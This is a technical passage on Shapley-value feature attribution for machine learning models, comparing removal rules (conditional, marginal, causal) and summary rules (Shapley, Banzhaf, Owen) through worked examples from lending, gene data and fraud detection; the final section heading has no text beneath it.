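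The difference between conditional and marginal removal is easy to see when two features, X1 and X2, are always equal. Suppose one program outputs X1 and another outputs X2, so they give the same answer for every case in the data. Conditional removal gives each feature a score of 0.25 in both programs. Marginal removal gives X1 a score of 0.5 and X2 a score of 0 in the first program, and the reverse in the second. If the sensor that measures X1 breaks, only the first program fails, but an engineer couldn't use the conditional scores to find out which program is at risk.

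Frye and colleagues see this as a strength. A model can take many algebraic forms that give the same output for all real cases, and they argue that the explanation should not depend on the form. This argument is convincing for some purposes. A lender that deletes sex from its model, but keeps other columns from which sex can be inferred, may treat every applicant as before. A regulator who cares about how the lender treats people has good reason to want the same attribution scores for both versions.

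Covert and colleagues concede that other rules may be preferable for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions. Their theorem assumes that removing a feature means not knowing its value, whereas Janzing and colleagues assume that it means not setting its value. The two arguments therefore do not contradict each other, and neither shows which meaning a user should choose.

### A loan and a leukaemia drug

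In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on tasks they expected to favour different rules. For the first, they used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending website, to train a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores under each rule, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

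The experiment's result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal score. A real applicant also can't change one feature while everything else stays the same. Someone who takes a second job to raise their income may also pay off some debt. Still, the experiment shows that marginal scores predict what happens when someone edits the form, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to know.

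Their second task concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients' samples and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, which may include one that affects the response. Marginal removal gives the dropped genes no credit, while conditional removal spreads credit over the group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

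The model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean zero, illustrates this spreading. At the point (1, 1, 1), marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, and conditional removal gives the same scores if the features are independent. But if the features follow a normal distribution with equal variances, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, their conditional scores are 2.4 and 2.6. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5.

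The gene result is weaker evidence for conditional removal than it first appears. Chen and colleagues repeated the task with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and marginal scores then did about as well as conditional scores had done with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what they needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So a biologist who wants to spread credit across related genes can change the model instead of the removal rule.

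Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on the health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then scored body mass index, which was not an input. Marginal removal gave it zero, but conditional removal gave it some credit because it correlates with the inputs. The other features' scores shrank as a result. They suggest that conditional removal could help detect a model's hidden dependence on an excluded sensitive feature, although they admit that an ordinary correlation analysis could do so too.

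Chen and colleagues consider marginal removal the best choice for most uses that aim to explain the model itself. But Sarpong and Commey report that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland recommended conditional removal for risk management, because marginal removal can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

### The dilemma

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional removal a catch-22. In their example, a model's third input is always the product of the other two, so if X1 = 2 and X2 = 3, then X3 must be 6. But to find the value of keeping X1 and X2, marginal removal draws X3 from other cases and might run the model with X3 = −1. The training data contained no input like this, so the model's output may have nothing to do with what it learned.

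The effect can be as large as we like. Suppose one model outputs X3 and another outputs X3 + 100(X3 − X1·X2). In real data, X3 always equals X1·X2, so the two models agree, and both output 1 at (1, 1, 1). If X1 and X2 are independent and average zero, X3 also averages zero. At this point, marginal removal then gives the coalition of X1 and X2 a value of 0 in the first model and −100 in the second.

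Marginal removal can produce absurd combinations in real datasets too. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) mentions census records in which it can create a husband who has never married. Someone can exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves well on unrealistic inputs, so that its attribution scores make it look fair.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues found that marginal removal can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to the opposite value from the rest. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal removal failed for a quarter of the outliers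 when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal did worse because mixing a normal record near 0 with a normal record near 1 creates a new outlier, so it kept producing records that the model flagged.

Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. It also requires a second model of how the features vary together, which may be wrong. The scores also change if we add a duplicate of an existing column.

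Matching each rule to its own question resolves part of this dilemma. Someone who wants to know what the features reveal need not object when features the model does not use receive credit. The problem of impossible inputs is harder to resolve. An engineer may want to know how a model responds to its inputs, but probably means inputs it could receive. Marginal removal averages over both these inputs and many that will never occur, and the scores do not show how much each kind contributed.

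*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets the inputs as in an intervention but discards any combination too far from the data. This helps with the product example. But if X1 and X2 always agree, the only allowed input with X2 = 1 is (1, 1), so keeping X2 alone gives a value of 1, and X2 again receives an attribution of 0.25 even though the model doesn't use it. When two features always move together, no rule that stays within the data can distinguish the one the model uses from the other.

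### Estimating the conditional average

One way to estimate the conditional average is to average the model's predictions over the cases in the dataset that match the applicant on the kept features. This works for a few yes-or-no features but fails for continuous ones. If nobody else earns exactly $31,417, the applicant is the only match once income is kept, and the estimate is the model's prediction for that applicant. If the applicant's value is unique for every feature, the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are equal regardless of the model.

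Researchers estimate the conditional average in several ways. They can assume that the features follow a convenient distribution, such as the multivariate normal, for which a formula gives the conditional average of any linear model. They can also train a generative model to fill in missing features with plausible values. They then fill the gaps many times, run the original model on each completed case, and average the outputs.

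A surrogate model skips the filling-in. It is a second model, g, that takes a case with some features hidden and learns to reproduce the original model's output. Training minimises

E[(f(X) − g(Xₛ))²]

over random cases and random coalitions. The best guess under squared error is the average, so a perfect surrogate outputs the conditional average for every coalition. Covert and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy loss. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, who built both kinds of estimator, found the surrogate more accurate and stable and the generative model more flexible.

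Neither can be trusted without checking. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that a surrogate learns only from cases in the dataset, so if it is flexible enough, it ends up with the average over exact matches, which is the estimate it was meant to improve on. Its error can also stay low after someone has tampered with the training objective, so a low error doesn't guarantee good scores.

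When a method removes a word by filling in another, the replacement adds its own meaning, even if it fits the sentence. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The model gave one altered version, "plot is fun but brief", a 3 percent chance of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raised this to 51 percent, so the score for "plot" partly reflects "practice". Averaging over more replacements should reduce this effect, though it takes longer.

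The packages shapr and xplainfi compute conditional scores, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, neither provides confidence intervals with proven coverage for them.

### Causes in the world

Both marginal and conditional removal ignore what causes what outside the computer. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a rule that takes it into account:

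F(x, S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]

This looks like Janzing and colleagues' formula, but here we intervene on the features themselves, not on the numbers in the form. Raising someone's income may change their debt, and the average has to include that change. To use this rule, we need a causal diagram of the features, or at least a partial ordering of them.

Suppose a model takes the season and the temperature as inputs but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Heskes and colleagues compare two days at 13 °C, one in winter and one in autumn. Marginal removal gives both days the same explanation, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. To use invented numbers, suppose each degree adds 100 rentals and the average temperature is 15 °C over the year, 5 °C in winter and 16 °C in autumn. The model predicts 200 rentals fewer than average on both days, and marginal removal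 attributes the whole difference to the temperature. The causal rule attributes −500 to the season and +300 to the temperature on the winter day, and +50 and −250 on the autumn day.

Heskes and colleagues use the term "indirect effect" for the part of a feature's score that comes from its influence on other features. Marginal scores contain only direct effects, so they miss root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through other measurements. Conditional scores include indirect effects, but they also credit a feature that doesn't influence the others but only shares a cause with them.

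In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige pursue the same goal by changing the summary rule. They keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The table shows both approaches for the model that outputs X1, with 90 percent agreement as before.

| Why X1 and X2 agree | Causal removal | Conditional removal, causes first |
|---|---|---|
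| X1 causes X2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

The data and the model are the same in every row, so nobody could use them to choose between the rows. In the last row, the asymmetric method has no cause to put first, so it gives the ordinary conditional scores. These credit X2, although changing X2 would not affect X1 or the output.

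Putting causes first can change the scores considerably. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. With ordinary conditional scores, sex scored relatively low. When they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, sex got the highest score. This is because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help predict income.

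The asymmetric method is also sensitive to causal links that have no effect. Heskes and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If we declare X1 a cause of X2 with a strength of zero, the scores change to 0 and ½. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), which applies asymmetric Shapley values to gene data, states that restricting the orders makes no difference under marginal removal. That is true of models that add up separate effects but not, as this example shows, of models whose features interact. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's dependence on prior causal knowledge a significant limitation, since two analysts with different beliefs about the causes can get different scores from the same model and data.

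## What does a Shapley value measure that other summaries do not?

A game has one value for every coalition, so ten features give 1,024 values. That is too many to show, so every summary rule has to discard some information. The information that Shapley values keep depends on exactly what they average.

### Size first, then members

We can rewrite the Shapley formula for feature i as

φᵢ = (1/d) × [ Aᵢ(0) + Aᵢ(1) + … + Aᵢ(d − 1) ]

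where Aᵢ(k) is the feature's average marginal contribution to coalitions of exactly k other features. So the Shapley value is the expected change when the feature joins a coalition that we pick in two steps. We first draw a size, with every size from zero to d − 1 equally likely. Then we draw the members, with every coalition of that size equally likely. This matches the random orders in Shapley's definition, because a feature in a random order is equally likely to come first, second or last.

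People often shorten this to "the average marginal contribution over all coalitions". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, uses almost these words to explain the correct formula. Taken literally, they describe another rule, the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ᵈ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

John Banzhaf devised the Banzhaf value in the 1960s to measure power in weighted voting. A feature's Banzhaf value is the expected change in a coalition's value when the feature joins it, if we flip a fair coin to decide whether each other feature is in the coalition.

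Coin flips rarely produce very small or very large coalitions. With ten features, the other nine form 512 coalitions, and 252 have four or five members, so the Banzhaf value puts nearly half its weight on those two sizes. The Shapley value puts a fifth of its weight there. With 101 features, coalitions of 40 to 60 other features get about 96 percent of the Banzhaf weight and 21 percent of the Shapley weight.

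The phrase "equal weights" can describe either the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, say that the Shapley value uses uniform weights, meaning that each coalition size counts equally. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, say that the Banzhaf value uses uniform weights, meaning that each coalition counts equally.

In the bank example, the Banzhaf scores are 8, 10 and 12, the same as the Shapley values. Both rules split a joint effect of two features in half, so they differ only when three or more features interact. If an effect requires three features together, each gets a third of it under Shapley and a quarter under Banzhaf. If it requires ten, the shares are a tenth and 1/512.

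### One game, six summaries

Suppose a card company's model flags a payment (output 1) if the amount is large and the payment comes from abroad, arrives at night, or both. Otherwise, it outputs 0. We want to explain why it flagged a large payment from abroad at night. We use baseline removal, with a small domestic daytime payment as the baseline.

A coalition has value 1 if it contains the amount and at least one of the place and the time, and 0 otherwise. This is the same game as the glove market, with the amount as Ann's left glove. The table lists the results in the order amount, place, time.

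| Summary rule | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | (1, 0, 0) | How far does the output fall if we take away only this feature? |
| Include one feature | (0, 0, 0) | How far does the output rise if we add only this feature to the baseline? |
| Shapley value | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | How much does this feature add, on average, to a coalition of random size? |
| Banzhaf value | (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) | How much does it add, on average, if a coin flip decides whether we keep each other feature? |
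| Mean when included | (3/4, 1/2, 1/2) | What is the average output if we keep this feature and flip a coin for each of the others? |
| Smallest sufficient set | {amount, place} or {amount, time} | Which few features are enough to produce the flag? |

The amount adds nothing to the empty coalition, 1 to either coalition of one other feature, and 1 to the coalition of place and time. Its Shapley value is the average over these three coalition sizes, (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The place changes the output only when it joins the amount alone, which is one of the two coalitions of size one, so its Shapley value is (0 + ½ + 0)/3 = 1/6. The Banzhaf value here is the fraction of coalitions in which adding the feature changes the output, which is 3/4 for the amount and 1/4 for the place.

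All six results are correct. If the cardholder asks whether the payment would have gone through in the morning, the answer is no, and the time's removal score of 0 is correct. But someone who read the removal scores as a full account would wrongly conclude that place and time were irrelevant, because a large domestic payment during the day would have gone through.

The mean when included, which RISE uses for images, is harder to interpret because a feature can have a positive score without affecting the model's output. If we added the card's colour, which the model ignores, it would score 3/8, the average value of all coalitions. Every score under this rule is that average plus half the feature's Banzhaf value, so the rule ranks features exactly as the Banzhaf value does, which is enough for a heat map.

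Subset selection gives a list of features instead of scores. In this example, either of two pairs of features is enough for a flag, and a method that reports only one pair does not show that the other is also enough. Meaningful Perturbations, which looks for features to remove, would select only the amount.

Selection methods also usually need the user to choose a setting. For L2X, the setting is the size of the set, and with a size of one, all three features tie at 0. INVASE and REAL-X pick the set S with the highest v(S) − λ|S|, where λ is a penalty per feature. In our game, they select one of the two pairs if λ is below ½ and no features if λ is higher.

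Naudot and colleagues also describe a summary that gives the average rise in value as coalitions grow by one feature, regardless of which feature is added. For the flagged payment, the average rise is 0 for the first feature added, 2/3 for the second and 1/3 for the third. This summary could interest someone who wants to know how much evidence the model needs before it flags a payment.

### Four scores from one regression

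Covert and colleagues show that the removal, inclusion, Banzhaf and Shapley scores all come from fitting a linear model to the game, much as LIME does. We approximate the value of each coalition by a starting value b₀ plus a score bᵢ for each member, and choose these numbers to minimise

Σ π(S) × [ b₀ + Σ bᵢ − v(S) ]²

The outer sum runs over all coalitions and the inner one over the members of S. The weight π(S) says how much an error on coalition S matters. Four choices of weight give the four scores:

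| Weight π(S) | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1 if S lacks at most one feature, otherwise 0 | Remove one feature |
| 1 if S has at most one feature, otherwise 0 | Include one feature |
| 1 for every coalition | Banzhaf value |
| (d − 1) / [ C(d, \|S\|) × \|S\| × (d − \|S\|) ] | Shapley value |

C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The Shapley weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so we treat their weights as infinite. This forces the fit to be exact for both coalitions, which guarantees efficiency.

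With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a Shapley weight of 1/10, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. These weights apply to the values of coalitions, so they differ from the earlier weights on marginal contributions, but they produce the same scores.

With three features, the six coalitions between empty and full all have a Shapley weight of 1/3, so the Shapley and Banzhaf fits for the flagged payment differ only in whether they must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. The Banzhaf fit gives the empty coalition a value of −1/4 instead of the true value of 0, and its scores add up to 5/4. However, it has a smaller total squared error over all eight coalitions, 1/2 compared with 2/3 for the Shapley fit.

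In the regression, choosing between these rules means choosing where to tolerate errors, because no additive model can reproduce this game. Removal scores are exact for the full coalition and for coalitions missing one feature, but they wrongly imply that a large amount alone triggers a flag. Inclusion scores are exact for the baseline and for single features, but they miss every coalition that triggers a flag.

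Giving all coalitions the same weight also makes whether we keep one feature independent of whether we keep another. We can then divide the variation in the game's values into separate parts, in a way that Shapley weights would not allow. For the flagged payment, 60 percent of the variation comes from the amount alone, about 7 percent each from place and time, and 27 percent from interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), a study of features inside neural networks, samples features independently to allow this kind of division.

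### What efficiency buys

Of the four scores, only the Shapley value always divides the full change in output among the features. In the bank example, the Shapley values add up to the 30-point rise in predicted risk, while the removal scores add up to 38 and the inclusion scores to 22. If a bank wants to tell an applicant how the 30 points break down, it needs scores that add up to 30.

Many users only want to know which features matter most. Kwon and Zou point out that multiplying every score by the same constant breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone deciding whether to drop one column doesn't need efficiency either, because the other columns' scores don't affect the decision. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) argues for using Banzhaf values to explain tree models, even though they lack efficiency.

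The Banzhaf value has a different property, called 2-efficiency. If we merge two features into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. Suppose the card company combines place and time into a single column called "context". The Banzhaf value of context is 1/2, the sum of 1/4 for place and 1/4 for time. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of place and time added up to only 1/3. The amount's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the model flags the same payments as before. So a Shapley value depends partly on how finely we divide the inputs into features. Covert and colleagues say that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use.

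The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also cover, accounts for groups without merging their features. It averages only over orders in which each group's features are added consecutively. With place and time as a group, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1, and the group's total matches the Shapley value of the merged column. The user has to specify the groups, and two features with the same effect can get different scores if they belong to different groups.

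### The case for Shapley values

Covert and colleagues argue that, of the summaries they examine, the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation because it divides the whole change in output, accounts for every coalition and gives each feature its own score. Summaries that remove or include one feature use a single marginal contribution and ignore interactions. Removal scores can be near zero for every feature in a correlated group, even when the group matters a great deal. Banzhaf values account for interactions but don't divide the total. Subset selection gives no degrees of importance and may pick only one feature from a correlated group. Covert and colleagues add that how serious these shortcomings are depends on the use.

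A product of ten features shows why efficiency can matter. Suppose the output is 1 when all ten features are present and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02 and the removal scores to 10. The Shapley values are 0.1 each, so they add up to 1 and divide the output equally.

Different games can have the same Shapley values, so "most complete" can't mean that we could work out the game from the scores. For example, in another model the amount might always add 2/3 and the place and time always add 1/6 each. That model would have the same Shapley values as the one that flagged the payment. But without the amount, its output would be 1/3 instead of 0, and it would reach 1 only with all three features.

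Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the scores are even less informative. A model multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Removing any of them marginally makes the expected output zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the output regardless of its value. With three features and the input (10, 0.1, 1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. The equal split is reasonable if the aim is to share credit, because the product depends on all three features, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which input is unusually large.

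### Effects that cancel

A feature can raise the output in some coalitions and lower it in others. Naudot and colleagues construct a game with three features in which these effects cancel. The output is 1 for feature 1 alone and for features 2 and 3 together, and 0 for every other coalition. Feature 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, 0 to either other feature alone, and −1 to the other two together. Its Shapley value is therefore (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, and the Shapley values of features 2 and 3 are also 0.

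Removing feature 1 from the full coalition would change the output from 0 to 1, so its removal score is −1. Feature 1 therefore matters to the output even though its Shapley value is 0. The dummy property guarantees a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output, but a feature may also score zero when it changes the output a lot.

Other summaries have the same problem. The Banzhaf values in this game are also all 0, and removal scores miss cases where either of two features is enough. Naudot and colleagues prove that if adding a feature never lowers a coalition's value, and the value isn't zero for every coalition, at least one Shapley value is positive. If adding a feature always raises the value, each feature's Shapley value also has the same sign as that feature's removal score.

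Cancellation is mainly a problem for scores that explain single predictions, because a feature can push a prediction up or down. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) raises this objection to local Shapley values but exempts Shapley Effects, which measure explained variance over the whole dataset. Marginal contributions to explained variance are never negative, because knowing another feature can't reduce the variance that an optimal prediction explains.

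### Coalitions that nobody would use

Shapley values average over coalitions of every size, many of which predict badly. Amoukou and Brunel see no strong justification for including those coalitions. We may learn little about a feature's role in a good model from its average contribution to all possible models, most of which are poor. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than leave-one-covariate-out and offer little beyond it.

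The objection also applies to single predictions, even when the features are independent and the calculations exact. Amoukou and Brunel use a model that switches between two formulas depending on one feature. A lender's model of this kind might use income for applicants under 30 and debt for everyone else. Age, income and debt are independent, and half the applicants are under 30. One applicant is 25 and has debt that would add 8 points to the predicted risk, relative to average debt, if the debt formula applied.

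The model does not use this applicant's debt, so removing it from the full coalition changes nothing. But when we remove age as well, there is a 50 percent chance that the debt formula applies, so debt adds 4 points on average. Debt joins before age in half of all orders, which gives it a Shapley value of 2 points. If the applicant asks whether their debt counted against them, we should say no. The 2 points come from coalitions in which we pretend not to know the applicant's age. Amoukou and Brunel prove a more general version of this result for models made of linear pieces.

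Redundant features cause a similar problem for global scores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.6, where the outcome is a multiple of the first. The second feature alone explains 36 percent of the variance in the outcome but adds nothing once we know the first. Its Shapley value for explained variance is half of 36 percent, or 18 percent, and the first feature gets the other 82 percent. The second feature's removal score, however, is zero. The credit that unused features received in the earlier examples therefore depended on the summary rule as well as on conditional removal.

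Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, a test that Shapley values fail. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same criticism with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add no information about the outcome. Yet if X1 and the noise at each step have equal variances, the Shapley values give X1 about 11 percent of the explained variance and X2 about 28 percent. *MinShap* replaces the Shapley average with a rule designed to detect redundancy. That makes sense for someone choosing which features to keep, but a scientist looking for the origin of an effect might want X1 to get some credit.

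Kwon and Zou tested whether weighting coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value would rank features better. They simulated a linear model with 100 correlated features and ranked the features for each case. They then revealed the features in that order and added up the gaps between the full prediction and the best guess from the revealed features, so a lower total is better. The total was 1.65 with Shapley values, 1.49 with removal scores, and 0.77 with their own method, WeightedSHAP, which chose weights to minimise this total.

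The comparison with WeightedSHAP shows that weighting coalition sizes equally can be far from the best choice for this task. It doesn't show that WeightedSHAP's weights are better in general, because the method was designed so that it could not do worse than Shapley values on the measure it minimised. The simulation also provides a practical argument for averaging, since contributions to the largest coalitions were the most informative but the hardest to estimate, and Shapley values had the smallest estimation error of the three methods.

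### Who wants to know this?

The Shapley value has an exact meaning. It is the average change when a feature joins a coalition of random size. But a defender of the pluralist reply should also be able to name someone who wants to know this average.

Suppose a hospital receives a patient's test results in random order, with all orders equally likely, and wants to know how much each test improves the forecast, on average, when it arrives. The Shapley value is this average if removal is conditional and the behaviour is the forecast's error. In practice, hospitals take blood pressure before they order a scan, so the orders would not be equally likely. An average over the orders that occur in practice would be more useful to them.

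A more common reason to use Shapley values is to divide a total fairly when nothing justifies putting one feature before another. Users with this goal aren't interested in random coalitions themselves. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives the example of a biologist who may want to know which of several correlated genes carry a predictive signal, including those whose information is available elsewhere. Removal scores treat shared information as redundant, which suits someone choosing which genes to measure but not this biologist.

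To divide shared information between features, Du and colleagues convert the features into independent ones, score those, and translate the scores back. They don't recommend Shapley values for this purpose. For linear models with normally distributed features, their method reproduces a classical way of dividing the explained variance. For the two features with a correlation of 0.6, the classical formula gives 82 and 18 percent, the same as the Shapley values, even though the method doesn't average over coalitions.

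Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain why this division is still a choice. A house's floor area and its number of rooms carry some of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each measurement adds to the other should leave out this shared information, but someone who wants to know which measurements are useful predictors should count it. Shapley values split the credit for it between the two measurements, which may not be what either person wants.

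## How is a method matched to a question?

Suppose a manager at the bank asks how important income is to the lending model. The manager needs to say what to compare before anyone can choose a method. The manager may want to compare the model's current error with the error of the best model the bank could build without asking about income, or the risk the model predicted for one applicant with the risk it would have predicted if the form had shown an average income. So the first step is to describe two situations that differ only in the feature of interest.

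Once we have both situations, the three choices mostly follow. The removal rule depends on what changes between them:

- If the column stays on the form and only its content changes, we need baseline or marginal removal.
- If the bank stops collecting the column and builds a new model, we need retraining.
- If someone simply knows less about the same applicant, we need conditional removal.

The model behaviour is whatever we measure in both situations. The summary rule depends on whether the other features are present. If they are all present in both situations, we remove one feature, and if they are all absent, we include one. Shapley values are suitable if we compare having every feature with having none and want to divide the difference among the features.

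Before making the three choices, we have to decide what counts as one feature. After making them, and before running anything, we should write down what a score of zero would mean and show it to the person who asked the question. For example, if zero means that the bank could drop the column without losing accuracy, an auditor can't use the score to determine whether the current model uses that column.

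Covert and colleagues give only general advice of this kind, such as using conditional removal to detect bias from a sensitive attribute or to learn about relationships in the world. Sarpong and Commey pair each of their five choices with a question, such as "Compared to what?" for the reference, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The checklist can help readers identify which question a finished study answered, but whoever commissions the study still has to decide what to ask.

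That person also has to say what the question is about. In *xplainfi*, an R package, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish between one fitted model, the learning method that produced it and the population the data came from. An auditor cares about the model the bank uses, including its mistakes. A data scientist who retrains the model every month cares about the learning method, and needs scores from several refitted models. A researcher who studies why people default cares about the population, and should use the most accurate model available.

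### What counts as one feature?

All three choices require a list of features, and changing that list can change the scores. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1). The table gives the Shapley values with conditional removal before and after we add the copy.

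| Columns | A | B | Copy of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | – | 3/4 |
| A, B and a copy of B | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

The copy contains no new information, and the output is the same for every real case. But A's score rises, and B and its copy together get 1/3, less than B had alone. This happens because A adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 once we know B. A comes after B in half of the orders with two columns, and after B or its copy in two thirds of the orders with three. If ten columns all held B, A would score about 0.48.

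Marginal removal avoids the problem only if the model ignores the copy. In that case, the copy scores 0 and A and B keep their 3/8. If the model instead multiplies all three columns, its output is the same for every real case, but A's marginal score falls to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and the copy is a harmless-looking column that always matches it, two fairness audits of the same function can report different numbers.

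If we treat B and its copy as one feature, the conditional scores return to 3/8 each. Whether to group them depends on the comparison. If both columns come from the same question on the form, the bank can't drop one without the other, so they should count as one feature. If the bank buys them from two suppliers and might cancel one contract, they should count as two.

A similar problem arises when software turns a category into several columns. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation may attribute a low risk of lung cancer to both columns, which gives the patient the same information twice. For each such category, the researchers add up the scores of all its columns.

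Their experiments tested changes in how features are recorded. They trained models on US census survey data from Virginia to predict income and public health coverage. For one person, age ranked first, with a SHAP score of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each person's age with the median of their range. Age fell to fifth place for the same person, with a score of 0.37, although the model hadn't changed. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the score for race almost to zero.

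A small calculation may help explain why binning has this effect. Hwang and colleagues describe four imaginary applicants, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Their average age is 40. If a model adds one percentage point of risk for each year younger an applicant is, then with marginal removal the youngest applicant's age adds 10 points. If we instead group everyone under 50 and give them the group's median age, 40, the average becomes 42.5 and the same applicant's age adds only 2.5 points.

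But the model now treats a 30-year-old as a 40-year-old, so its prediction for that applicant has fallen by 10 points too, and we are explaining a different input. An auditor could notice this by comparing the exact predictions before and after binning. Comparing only the decisions might not be enough, since both explanations in the census example agreed with the model's decision. Hwang and colleagues also searched for ranges that hid age's importance while changing the predictions as little as possible, and these generally hid it better than equal ranges did.

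Each way of recording age defines its own question, as a defender of the pluralist reply can say, but an applicant who asks whether age counted against them means their actual age. To answer that question, the bank should keep age as the model receives it.

### Five scores from one dataset

We now apply the procedure to the two-feature population from earlier, where X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90 percent of the time. The outcome and the model's output both always equal X1, so the model makes no errors. We treat each column as one feature and use squared error over the dataset as the model behaviour. The table shows how five comparisons score the features.

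| Comparison | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column and run the same model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Retrain without the column | 0.09 | 0 |
| Train on the column alone instead of on nothing | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Shapley value, conditional removal | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value, marginal removal | 0.25 | 0 |

If we shuffle X1, the model receives the wrong value half of the time, and each mistake has a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.50. Guessing 0.5 every time, without any features, would give an error of only 0.25. The model does worse than this because it still relies on X1, which shuffling has made useless. So 0.50 measures the error caused by a fault, such as a database that mixes up customers' records, and it overstates how much accuracy the bank would lose by giving up the column.

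Marginal removal, as defined earlier, averages the model's predictions before measuring the error. In this example, the average prediction is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. The permutation test measures the error for each shuffled value separately, which doubles the score in this example.

If the bank retrains without X1, the new model can use X2. It predicts 0.9 when X2 is 1 and 0.1 when X2 is 0. It is off by 0.1 in 90 percent of cases and by 0.9 in the rest, so its error is

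0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Retraining without X2 does not increase the error, because X1 already determines the answer. Guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Using X1 alone reduces this to 0, and using X2 alone reduces it by 0.16, to 0.09.

The conditional Shapley value is the average of these two comparisons, since a feature comes either first or last:

φ₁ = ½ × (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.17

φ₂ = ½ × (0.16 + 0) = 0.08

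So X2 scores 0.08 because it would add 0.16 if we didn't have X1. The two scores sum to 0.25, the full value of having both columns. But neither score measures the effect of a decision the bank might make. A manager who read 0.08 as the accuracy lost by dropping X2 might keep paying for a column that adds nothing once the bank has X1, since it seems to account for about a third of the model's accuracy. The manager would also overestimate the loss from dropping X1, which is 0.09 rather than 0.17.

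The distinction between the model and the population matters here too. Suppose the model mistakenly outputs the wrong column, X2, and has an error of 0.10. Shuffling X2 raises the error by 0.40, to 0.50, while shuffling X1 leaves it unchanged. These scores describe the faulty model correctly, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which column determines the outcome.

### What a score of zero shows

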